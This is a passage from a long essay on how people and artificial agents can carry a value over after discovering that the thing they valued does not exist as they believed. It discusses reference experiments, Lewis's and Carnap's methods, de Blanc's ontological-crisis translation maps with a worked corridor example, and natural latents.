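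Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, pooled the studies that had kept the original design. In those studies, 55 per cent of Westerners and 36 per cent of East Asians gave Kripke's answer to Gödel stories. The results varied a great deal between studies, for reasons the researchers could not fully identify, and they were not surprised that one attempt to replicate the original finding had failed.

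For someone rescuing a value, the disagreement within each group matters more than the difference between the groups. Mallon and colleagues report that as many as 45 per cent of the Americans rejected Kripke's answer to one of the stories. They consider whether each person's words might refer in whatever way fits that person's own judgements. Two neighbours could then say "Beliefs exist" and "Beliefs do not exist" and both be right, without disagreeing. Since hardly anyone knows how they would judge all the relevant cases, people would rarely know whether they disagreed about anything.

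The consequences for values would be even stranger, since two neighbours who had revered the ether for exactly the same reasons might have to respond differently to its loss because they disagreed about Gödel and Schmidt.

The stories may not even measure how names refer. In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja rewrote them with words for tools and games in place of names. In one, students learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments really measure the spectrum of light. Toorman and Haukioja think a tool word refers to whatever has the right function, so the causal theory should be false of it. Yet in an experiment with 1,193 British participants, a clear majority of answers to ten of the twelve tool and game stories were supposedly causal. They suspect that some participants repeat what the narrator told them.

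Five later online studies, with over 2,000 Mandarin speakers in total, found a similar pattern for tool and game words. They confirmed the cultural difference for the Gödel story but did not find it consistently in Kripke's other case or Putnam's distant-planet case.

### How people use the words

The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks researchers should observe how people use a word rather than ask them what it refers to, because knowing how to use a word does not make someone an authority on how it refers. He and Nicolas Porot told participants about an astronomer, Tsu Ch'ung Chih, who had stolen the discovery that made him famous, and asked whether it was true that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar. According to figures that Toorman and Haukioja collected, between 81 and 96 per cent of answers in this and three similar tests fitted the causal theory. But in the same figures, answers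 fitted the theory almost as often when stories of this design used words for tools instead of names.

Most concepts that people might want to rescue are more like words for kinds of thing than names of individuals. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for kinds follow the causal theory in some conversations and the description theory in others.

One example is the catoblepas, which medieval scholars described as a kind of bull with a head too heavy to lift. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) wrote their own version of the story, in which it also has scales and poisonous breath. Historians then discover that the scholars had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. Devitt and Porter asked 80 people what textbooks should say about the catoblepas, so that they would use the word in their own sentences. Of the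 53 who answered clearly, 30 treated it as a real animal and 23 did not.

In one group given a ready-made statement, 89 per cent agreed that catoblepas were real animals that people had described falsely. In another, 82.5 per cent agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Devitt and Porter then showed both statements to 62 people, and half of them contradicted themselves, nearly always by agreeing with both.

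If the word is ambiguous, as Nichols and colleagues think, people may choose whichever meaning makes the statement they are judging true. But the participants showed no sign in their explanations of having noticed two meanings, and those who rated their confidence averaged more than 8 out of 10. Devitt and Porter suspect that the experiment was at fault, because participants had only just encountered the word and had not learned to use it competently. They also doubt that any single theory fits all words for natural kinds.

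Suppose a medieval nobleman left money to protect the catoblepas, and his trustees must decide whether to spend it on wildebeest. Half of Devitt and Porter's participants would apparently say both that the catoblepas existed and that it didn't, so the trustees would do better to read the nobleman's letters. They might learn that he enjoyed watching the herds, in which case he wanted to protect wildebeest, or that he hoped a beast with poisonous breath would guard his border, in which case he didn't. Either way, they can decide how to spend the money without settling what "catoblepas" refers to.

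### Choosing a theory of reference for its usefulness

The philosopher Mark Pinder thinks that people who argue from reference do not need to discover which theory of reference is correct, because they can choose one. He relies on *explication*, a method associated with Rudolf Carnap, in which a theorist replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. For Carnap, a good replacement resembles the old concept in relevant respects, has precise rules for its use, helps people state general laws and, less importantly, is simple.

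Pinder's example is the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit a star, be massive enough for gravity to make it round, and have cleared its orbit of debris. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto failed. The astronomers chose a concept they expected to be useful, and chose how its reference would be fixed. They did not have to find out what ordinary speakers thought "planet" had referred to all along.

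Churchland could do the same with "belief". He could propose that psychologists use the word for whatever fits the everyday laws about beliefs closely enough. If nothing does, he can say there are no beliefs, in the sense psychologists ought to use. Pinder suggests a similar treatment of Boyd's "good", with a causal theory instead of a description theory. He adds that just announcing a new meaning gives nobody a reason to adopt it. The new concept has to do better than its rivals by Carnap's standards.

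This answers the experiments well, because surveys of what people think a word refers to cannot refute a decision about how to use it. It also partly closes Bishop and Stich's gap, because a theorist who decides what will count as a belief has also decided what "belief" will refer to.

But people choose concepts for a purpose, and the astronomers' purpose was to classify objects in space. A child who loved Pluto for being the smallest planet had no reason to love it less after 2006, because she had never cared whether Pluto had cleared its orbit. If she were choosing a successor to "planet" for her own use, she would choose one that included Pluto.

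The choice matters more for a concept such as pain, where the definition may decide whether fish count as feeling it. A neuroscientist might prefer a definition that helps her state laws about which drugs relieve pain. But someone who wants animals not to suffer can't choose a definition on that basis, because she must first decide what she objects to in pain.

Pinder offers his defence for theoretical work in fields such as biology and psychology, where this dependence on a purpose is harmless. It is a problem if someone uses the defence to find out what to value. Mallon and colleagues make a related point about scientific realism. If a philosopher adopts the causal theory because it supports realism, the theory gives him no independent reason to be a realist.

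A person who has decided what matters to her about pain may still want a precise definition, so that she can act consistently and other people can see when she doesn't. She would then use the word "pain" for certain states because she cares about them. The original argument was supposed to show the reverse, that she should care about those states because the word refers to them.

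## Ranking candidate successors by how well they fit

A person who can't learn from the old word what to value can still choose the candidate that best fits what she used to believe. The standard method comes from David Lewis, who first used it to define scientific terms such as "phlogiston". *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) extended it to everyday words for states of mind.

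### Lewis's method

Lewis introduces the method with a story about a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In the detective's account, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Nobody has heard these names before, but the listeners can work out whom the detective means by looking for three people who fit the whole account. If only Plum, Peacock and Mustard do, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

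The method works in the same way for a concept such as pain:

1. Collect the beliefs about pain that everyone holds and knows that everyone else holds. Lewis calls these platitudes. Injuries cause pain, for example, and pain makes people wince.
2. Replace the word "pain" with a variable throughout, which gives "Injuries cause *x*, and *x* makes people wince", and so on.
3. Look for the thing that makes this description true.

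If neuroscientists find that a certain brain state does what the description of pain requires, then that state is pain. Lewis argued that this identity follows logically from the meaning of "pain" and the facts about the brain, whereas his opponents thought that scientists adopt such identities only to keep their theories simple. If he is right, a person who has the description and the facts has no choice of successor, and any choice she has is about what to put in the description.

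The description must also use words that still make sense after the discovery. The detective's listeners already know what an attic is. The coin-collecting robot had no such shared vocabulary, so someone would have to compute the fit between its two models another way.

Old descriptions rarely fit anything perfectly. Suppose the detective made one small mistake, and Y really went to the attic at 11:37. The story is then true of nobody, but it would be silly to conclude that Y doesn't exist. Lewis applies the names to whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near. Something that satisfies most but not all of the old beliefs is a *near-realizer*. For words like "pain", Lewis requires only that a state satisfy most of the platitudes, so a few can be false.

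In a later paper, *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis sums up the idea by saying that "imperfect deservers of the name may yet deserve it well enough". He accepts that "well enough" is vague. He thinks, for instance, that there is no fact about whether "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen or to nothing.

He also changed his mind about ties. In 1972 he thought that a word with two equally good candidates names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. He later leaned towards calling such a word ambiguous. This makes a large difference to someone with a value to rescue, because a tie would then give her two things to choose between instead of meaning that she had lost the thing she valued.

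The length of the description matters too. As *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out, a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things and more likely to fit nothing. Someone whose only belief about warmth is that it feels pleasant could accept a blanket or a piece of music as its successor. If she adds that warmth is a fluid that nobody can create or destroy, she has no candidates.

### Scoring solidity

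"Most of the beliefs" is a rough standard, and it is natural to try to replace it with a score. Eddington's table makes a convenient test. People believe that a solid thing fills its space, resists penetration, bears weight and keeps its shape. Modern physics contains at least three properties that might succeed solidity:

- *Locked atoms.* The atoms keep roughly fixed positions relative to one another, as they do in wood and steel but not in water.
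- *Close packing.* The atoms are so close together that it is hard to squeeze them any closer. Water has this property as well as steel.
- *Spread-out electrons.* Physicists do not picture electrons as tiny balls with gaps between them. They describe each electron as spread over a region, so there is some trace of electrons practically everywhere inside a table. The same is true of air, though the traces are much fainter.

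The scores below are invented for illustration. A candidate gets 1 if it fits a belief, 0.5 if it partly fits and 0 if it doesn't.

| Belief | Locked atoms | Close packing | Spread-out electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills its space | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Resists penetration | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bears weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keeps its shape | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Locked atoms get 0 for filling space because a dry sponge has locked atoms but is full of holes. Close packing gets half marks for bearing weight because water, which is closely packed, holds up a boat but not a dinner plate.

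Now suppose that a carpenter and a metaphysician each have ten points to divide among the four beliefs. These weights are also invented. The carpenter gives 1 point to filling space and 3 to each of the others. The metaphysician, who shares Eddington's interest in continuous substance, gives 7 points to filling space and 1 to each of the others. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives these totals:

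| Candidate | Carpenter | Metaphysician |
|---|---|---|
| Locked atoms | 9 | 3 |
| Close packing | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Spread-out electrons | 1 | 7 |

The carpenter and the metaphysician rank the candidates in opposite orders, although they agree about the physics and about every score in the first table. If a third person gave 5 points to filling space and divided the other 5 equally, locked atoms and spread-out electrons would tie. On Lewis's later view, "solidity" would then be ambiguous as she uses it.

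Counting the beliefs equally would not let her avoid weights, because equal counting is also a choice of weights. The result also depends on how she divides up the beliefs, so she could change it by rewriting the list without changing her mind about anything. If the four beliefs are listed separately, locked atoms win because they satisfy three. But resisting penetration, bearing weight and keeping a shape are closely related. Someone who listed them as a single belief, "is rigid", would have only two beliefs, and locked atoms and spread-out electrons would satisfy one each. The metaphysician could go further and split "fills its space" into "has no holes", "has no gaps too small to see" and "is the same all the way through".

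A second problem with adding up points is that strength in one respect can make up for complete failure in another. A cheap, light and beautiful chair could score well even if it were useless because it collapsed whenever anyone sat on it. Some beliefs act as requirements. Joyce calls these beliefs "non-negotiable" in *Error theory and motivation*.

Lewis allows for requirements as well. His example is the belief that nobody thinks he is in pain unless he is. If this were a requirement, nobody could wrongly believe he was in pain. But the platitudes define all the words for mental states together, so if one failed to apply to someone, they all would. If a man's brain even once produced the usual state of believing he was in pain without the usual state of pain, he would, strangely, have no beliefs, desires or other mental states at all. Lewis takes no position on whether the belief is a requirement,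 but the example is a good reason to use few requirements.

Philosophers have disagreed in this way about colour. Johnston reports in *How To Speak of The Colors* that some think nothing deserves to be called a colour unless seeing it reveals its whole nature. Descartes thought sight reveals less. He compared visual sensations to the sensations a blind man gets through his cane, which help him find things but don't resemble them. If seeing a colour must reveal its whole nature, no property that physicists find in surfaces can be a colour, however well it explains what people see.

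The top-ranked candidate may still not be good enough. The metaphysician's top candidate is a property that air also has, and she might reasonably prefer having no successor to having one that makes air count as solid.

### Where the weights come from

How widely people hold a belief is a poor guide to its weight, since even a universal belief can have a weight close to zero. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, uses the example of the old belief that water is an element. Even if everyone had held it, what people said about water would not have been systematically false.

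In Finlay's own subject, the result depends almost entirely on the weights. The philosopher J.L. Mackie held that moral claims presuppose values with authority over everyone, whatever they want. He thought nothing has such authority and concluded that ordinary moral claims are false. Finlay agrees that nothing has this authority but denies that the truth of moral claims depends on it. In his view, to call something good is to relate it to a standard or an end, and many things meet moral standards.

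Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, reaches a conclusion between these two. His candidate for value is, roughly, whatever people would be disposed to value if they imagined it as fully as possible. He concedes that, strictly speaking, this falls short of what people expect a value to be, but he thinks it comes close enough to deserve the name. He called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, takes this to mean that what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes.

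Mackie thus requires unconditional authority, Lewis considers it desirable but not necessary, and Finlay considers it irrelevant. The three could agree about everything people want, and would want on reflection, and still disagree about whether anything is good.

Joyce, who defends a view like Mackie's, appeals to what ordinary people would accept. Joyce argues that people once believed in absolute motion only because they had never thought much about the alternative, whereas they have long been familiar with the idea that morality is relative, and most reject it. Finlay replies that people can be wrong about what their own words refer to. They also have a motive for overstating morality's authority, since saying "That's wrong" is more likely to change someone's behaviour than saying "That's wrong by my standards". These are good reasons to doubt what people say about morality, but they don't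 show that the belief in its authority has no weight.

Someone rescuing a value can set this dispute aside, because she can find out how much each belief matters to her without analysing the word. For each belief, she can suppose that it alone is false and ask how much less she would want the thing. A carpenter who learns that oak has gaps between its atoms wants it no less, but he would look for another wood if he learned that oak sags under a plate. Similarly, a woman might imagine learning that morality has no authority over a man who cares about nobody. If she would be just as anxious to protect her neighbours from him, then morality's authority matters little to her rescue, even if Mackie is right about what "wrong" means.

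She has no doubt that she wants tables that hold plates, and she uses that preference to settle the one that the discovery put in doubt. People ordinarily make up their minds this way. Although she is using her values to find out what to value, this isn't circular, because the preference she relies on isn't the one in question.

The test is limited because people predict their own reactions badly and some features matter only in combination. A key that fits the lock but won't turn, for example, is useless. People can also adjust the weights until the candidate they hoped for comes first, so it helps to settle the weights before looking at the candidates. Even then, the score mainly helps people be consistent, and it can't correct them if they have misjudged what matters to them.

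### Carnap's conditions

Theorists who use Carnap's method of explication, as Pinder did with the word "planet", look for a concept that improves on the old one, whereas Lewis looked for whatever the old beliefs fit best. The old concept can't be stated exactly, but Carnap asks theorists to begin by making it as clear as they can with examples and informal explanations (quoted in De Benedetto 2023).

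According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap's condition of similarity keeps the new concept relevant to what people used the old one for, while his other three conditions, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, make the replacement worthwhile. Fruitfulness comes in degrees, and the new concept should be more fruitful than the old. Simplicity only helps to choose between candidates that have met the other conditions.

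Temperature, one of Carnap's examples, is a very good replacement for the everyday idea of how warm a thing is. It is exact, appears in many laws, and usually agrees with touch. But a metal bench and a wooden bench left outside all night have the same temperature, and the metal one feels much colder because it draws heat out of the body faster. A physicist can accept this loss of similarity in return for the laws. The laws don't help someone who cared about warm benches because she likes to sit on them, and she would do better with a concept that distinguishes metal from wood.

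P.F. Strawson raised a general objection to Carnap's method in 1963. He said that to offer a scientific replacement to someone with a philosophical question about an ordinary concept is to "change the subject", like giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but no substitute for a special tool when the job is delicate.

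Pinder (2020), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, argues that the slogan about changing the subject does not fully capture Strawson's objection, and that the full objection withstands the usual replies. Among other things, Strawson wanted theorists to show exactly how the new concept is connected with the old one and where it departs from it. This requires examining the old concept, which is what puzzled people in the first place. The pocketknife comparison does not meet this demand.

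Some defenders of *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate improvement of concepts, also reply that a new concept doesn't change the subject if it serves the same purpose as the old one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that explication is common in law. For example, a legislator who replaces "too drunk to drive" with a blood alcohol limit changes the concept, but police still use the new concept to keep dangerous drivers off the road. Herman Cappelen replies that topics are broader than definitions, so people can go on discussing the same topic after a word's definition has changed. A bolder reply is that changing the subject is not a fault if the new subject is better.

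The bold reply does little to help rescue a value, because a person who wants to keep caring about what she cared about gains nothing from learning that some other concern would be more fruitful. Cappelen's reply may well be correct, but it isn't enough either, because two people can discuss the same topic and want opposite things. The reply about a concept's job is more promising, as long as the person values that job, but it still doesn't guarantee that the value carries over. In Eklund's 2026 paper, "ought" and "ought\*" have the same job, since each guides what its users do, but they apply to different acts.

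Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which he describes as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, from re-engineering them for other purposes. This makes the dispute easier to settle, because fruitfulness in Carnap's sense is a theoretical purpose. A person rescuing a value can borrow Carnap's list of criteria, but she has to replace "helps to state general laws" with something like "helps me to recognise and protect what I cared about", and she has to keep more similarity to the old concept than a physicist does.

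### Concepts with a fallback

Some concepts may specify their own successor in advance, much as a will can leave a house to the owner's sister or, if she has died, to a nephew. A *conditional concept* has a first choice that applies if the world contains the right kind of thing and a fallback that applies if it doesn't.

John Hawthorne and David Braddon-Mitchell proposed that concepts of conscious experience have this conditional structure. On their account, "pain" refers to a non-physical state if there are such states, and otherwise to a physical one. They wanted to answer an argument about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. Zombies seem conceivable, and many philosophers infer that they are possible and therefore that experience is not physical. The conditional account explains why zombies seem conceivable without assuming that they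 are possible. If the world contains non-physical pain, a physical copy of a person could lack it. Nobody can rule out by thinking alone that the world is like this, so zombies seem conceivable even if pain is in fact physical and every physical copy of a person would feel it.

In *On the Conditional Analysis of Phenomenal Concepts*, Alter (2007) argues that this answer to the zombie argument fails. But conditional concepts could still help rescue values, because a person can adopt a fallback whether or not her concept already had one. For example, she might decide that solidity is continuous substance if there is any, and locked atoms if there isn't.

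This differs from scoring, because the fallback doesn't compete with the first choice. Locked atoms could fit almost every belief about solidity and still not qualify as solidity in a world that contained continuous substance. Someone can also choose a fallback before she knows how the science will turn out, when she is less tempted to choose whatever will preserve her favourite value.

Few people write such clauses before the discovery. Someone who announces afterward that she had always meant locked atoms as her second choice may only be describing what she now wishes she had meant. A fallback also doesn't necessarily deserve all the value of the first choice. A diner who orders lobster, or cod if there is no lobster, has said what to bring her, but she wouldn't expect to pay the lobster price for cod.

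### When the best explanation leaves out what people prized

Fit can mean two things. A candidate has good *explanatory fit* if it accounts for what people observed and for most of what they believed. It has good *evaluative fit* if it has the features they valued in the old thing. The carpenter's choice has both kinds of fit, because he wants tables to hold things up, and the locked atoms in the wood do that. Choosing a successor is equally easy for most people in the cases of water and warmth.

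A successor to the concept of colour may preserve what one person valued in colour but not what another did. The leading physical candidate for a surface's colour is its reflectance, the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. This is an excellent successor for a dye manufacturer who wants two batches of cloth to match in both daylight and lamplight. But a painter might have loved red because just looking at it seemed to show her everything it was. Reflectance explains why she sees red when she looks at the cloth, but looking doesn't reveal the reflectance itself, which she would need an instrument to measure. She may find more of what she valued in the experience of seeing red, though the manufacturer couldn't use that experience as a standard for cloth.

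This kind of separation happens partly because scientists revising a concept tend to drop the features that explain nothing, and those may be the ones people valued, such as the metaphysician's continuous substance. If she chose a successor by explanatory fit alone, she would get a candidate that did well in every respect except the one she had cared about.

A person can ask separately which candidate best explains what she used to observe and which has most of what she would miss. If the same candidate is the answer to both, she can stop there. If the answers differ, she should attach her value to the candidate that has most of what she would miss and use the other for prediction. For example, the painter can keep loving the look of red and consult the reflectance curve when she orders more paint.

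## Translating values between two models of the world

The painter can compare the look of red with a reflectance curve because she understands both. The coin-collecting robot can't compare descriptions this way because its new model has no terms for coins. De Blanc's 2011 paper proposes a method for such agents that compares how the two models behave, so nobody has to describe what is in them.

A *translation map*, written φ, takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. If U is the agent's old utility function, the agent values a new state s at U(φ(s)), so its new utility function is U∘φ. The map runs from new to old because the old states already have values, and the agent now believes in the new model and needs values for its states.

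Often no single old state is a good match, so de Blanc lets φ assign probabilities to old states. If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a worthless one with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7. Before switching an agent on, a programmer could even write a utility function for one simple model she understands and use the method to translate it for every model the agent might later adopt.

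### Matching the models' predictions

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The agent's actions and sensors are the same in both models.

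He sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are identical apart from their labels, φ should pair each state with its counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a pairing.

Only the third requirement has much practical use, since nobody needs to replace a model with an identical one. De Blanc argues that two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and so should resemble each other. The argument is plausible when the old model is slightly wrong about the length of a room, but less so for classical and quantum physics, which make similar predictions about furniture yet describe its states very differently.

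To measure the resemblance, he adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse of φ. The two maps let each model simulate the other. For example, one can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the present state into old terms with φ, running the old model, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, this prediction nearly matches the new model's own. Computer scientists call such mutual simulation *bisimulation*.

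The size of the error is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares a true probability distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if something possible under P has zero probability under Q. If a coin is fair but someone thinks it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.74 bits, using logarithms to base 2. If the coin really lands heads 90 per cent of the time and they think it is fair, the divergence is only about 0.53 bits, so the order of P and Q matters.

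De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first half measures how badly the old model, used through the maps, predicts the new model's movements and sensor readings. The second half measures the reverse. For each table, D sums the divergences over all starting states. The terms for sensor readings follow the paper's prose rather than its printed formula, which puts an extra map in each term and leaves the tables with the wrong sizes to multiply.

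In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen an asymmetric measure. The asymmetry does little harm here, because he treats each model in turn as the truth and adds the results. But he gives no reason for preferring this measure to others. Another reader thought looking for a specific algorithm was "highly premature" while so many philosophical problems remained. De Blanc concedes part of this, describing his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he hopes it will prompt others to find better ones.

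### A corridor with an extra square

His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and if it pushes against an end wall, it stays where it is. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc thinks the most plausible choice is for the agent to go to the new right end. He allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it expected. Stopping short would make sense if the agent had really wanted to be three steps from the left end, which was the same place as the right end in a corridor of four squares.

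No pair of maps can make the two models agree completely. An agent at the left end reaches the other end in three moves according to the old model, and in four according to the new one. De Blanc therefore used a program that started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total error. It stopped at different maps on different runs. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
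|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old squares a new square corresponds to. The new end squares correspond to the old end squares, and the new middle square corresponds almost equally to the two old interior squares. The agent's old values were (0, 0, 0, 1), so its new values are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and it walks to the new right end, as de Blanc hoped.

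Much of this success comes from the sensor. Only the right end produces the reading "right end", so a map that paired the new right end with any other old square would predict the wrong reading. The interior squares all produce the same reading, so the program can distinguish them only by how the agent moves between them.

If the agent had instead valued only the third of the four old squares, its new values would be the third row of the table, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The fourth new square gets the full value and the middle one gets about half.

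This may or may not be what the agent wanted. If it liked the old third square for being next to the right end, the fourth square is the correct successor and the middle square should be worth nothing. If it liked the old third square for being two steps from the left end, the middle square should get the full value and the fourth should get none. The map treats these agents the same because they had the same utility function and the same model, and differed only in their reasons, which the utility function doesn't include.

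The half value also gives the agent a preference it didn't have before. Every action moves an agent that is inside the corridor, so the old agent could do no better than to step on and off its favourite square, which averaged 0.5 per step whether it stepped off to the left or to the right. With the translated values, stepping between the fourth square and the middle one averages 0.748, while stepping between the fourth square and the right end still averages 0.5. The agent now prefers to step off to the left, only because the map splits the middle square.

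It is not obvious that 0.496 is a probability, as averaging the old values assumes. It may only reflect a poor match between the old squares and the new ones. Someone who doesn't know whether a box contains a prize can open it and find out, but the agent in the corridor already knows where the middle square is, and no further exploration would show that it had "really" been the old third square.

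De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the end squares, and the old model's interior squares are recovered with a probability of about 0.85. But because the old model's four squares can't keep the new model's five distinct, the new middle square is recovered with a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

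### Colthurst's objection

In 2013 Thomas Colthurst objected that U∘φ is a well-formed utility function but probably not the one the agent wants. He imagines an agent that lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to be as far along as possible, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The natural map φ from new positions to old ones divides by ten and rounds down. U∘φ therefore assigns 9 to both position 90 and position 99, so an agent that wanted to go as far as possible would have no reason to go past 90.

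One reply is that φ can give probabilities, so the translated values need not jump. In the corridor, an agent that valued its old four squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would value the new five at 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. There are no flat stretches, but the last step is now worth about twice as much as the one before it, although the agent used to value every step equally. Equal steps would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The map smooths the values only where that reduces prediction errors.

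Colthurst proposes choosing the new utility function directly. The agent would start by judging some utility functions more plausible than others, such as smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. It would then pick the most plausible function for which the average value of the new states corresponding to each old state equals that old state's value. On the line, x/10 − 0.45 meets this condition. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere doesn't change the agent's choices, so it would walk all the way to 99.

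This repairs the example, but whether smoothness is desirable depends on the value. Every step away from a fire helps someone who wants to get as far from it as possible, but a person who wants to be indoors gains nothing by walking from the doorway to the back wall, and a smooth function would wrongly send her there. Colthurst accepts that this can't be decided by mathematics. The designer has to give the agent preferences about its own utility function.

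Colthurst has a smaller complaint, that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory tends to show how the theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, set a limit on relative velocities and explained how to combine them. This is a good point about physics, where it would often spare the agent a search. It helps less in the corridor, since counting five squares doesn't reveal which one is extra.

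### Concepts that another model is sure to contain

De Blanc's program returns the best map it can find, even if that map is poor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a good translation of a concept is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those observations with different *latent variables*. A latent variable is something in a model that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. For value rescue, we can think of the two agents as one agent before and after it changes its model.

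Two conditions matter:

- *Mediation.* Once the latent variable is known, the observations are independent, so learning one of them reveals nothing more about the other. If Λ is the variable, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either observation alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Someone who measured the molecules in either of two small, well-separated regions could estimate the temperature of the whole gas very precisely. Once she knew the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region would give her almost no information about those in the other.

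The theorem assumes that both agents' variables satisfy mediation, meaning that each model fully explains why the observations are related. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's variable also satisfies redundancy.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose the old variable satisfies redundancy, so that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal it. Given the new variable's value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities are guaranteed to be equal only if each has just one possible value, so the new variable's value determines the old variable's value.

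For the other direction, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the second agent could use X₁ as its latent variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. The agent could equally use X₂. An old variable that is recoverable from every permitted choice must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

The function in the theorem, g, is a translation map for one concept. An agent that valued temperatures by a function U can value the states of its new model by U(g(new variable)). Unlike the map for the corridor, g doesn't split any state between two old ones, because it gives a single temperature for each value of the new variable.

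Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept is likely to survive a future theory. This would be more useful than identifying the surviving concepts in hindsight, which critics accuse scientific realists of doing. But the guarantee covers only new theories that agree with the old one about the two observations and fully explain how they are related. A new theory is often adopted because it predicts something different. In the corridor, the two models disagree about what the agent will see after three moves from the left end, so the theorem doesn't apply to that sequence of readings. The models don't have to agree about everything else, so a scientist may still find two parts of the world where the theorem applies.

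### When the match is only approximate

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observation alone, and the observations are independent once that quantity is known.

Suppose two fair coins are linked so that they show the same face 90 per cent of the time. Every combination of faces sometimes occurs, so no informative fact about the pair can be worked out with certainty from each coin separately. A constant can be, but it doesn't explain why the coins usually match. If the concept is the first coin's face, the coins are independent given the concept, but anyone who saw only the second coin would still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Two agents could model these coins perfectly well with concepts that don't translate exactly into each other.

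Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If the conditions hold to within small errors, knowing the new variable leaves little uncertainty about the old one.

They illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is in effect whichever face came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so mediation holds exactly. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error:

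0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Someone who knew the bias would have, on average, at most this much uncertainty about Carol's median, which is about as much as they would have about a yes-or-no question they could answer correctly 98 per cent of the time. A person who cared which face was in the majority could therefore adopt a theory that mentions only the bias and lose very little. But someone who cared about the exact bias couldn't recover it from a theory that recorded only majorities, because the median doesn't reveal the bias.

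But the average does not show where the errors occur. If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, there is practically no doubt about the majority. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. In an election, those would be the close races, where people most want to know who won. A small average error in bits can therefore come from the cases that matter most to the agent.

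### Extensions of the theorem in 2026

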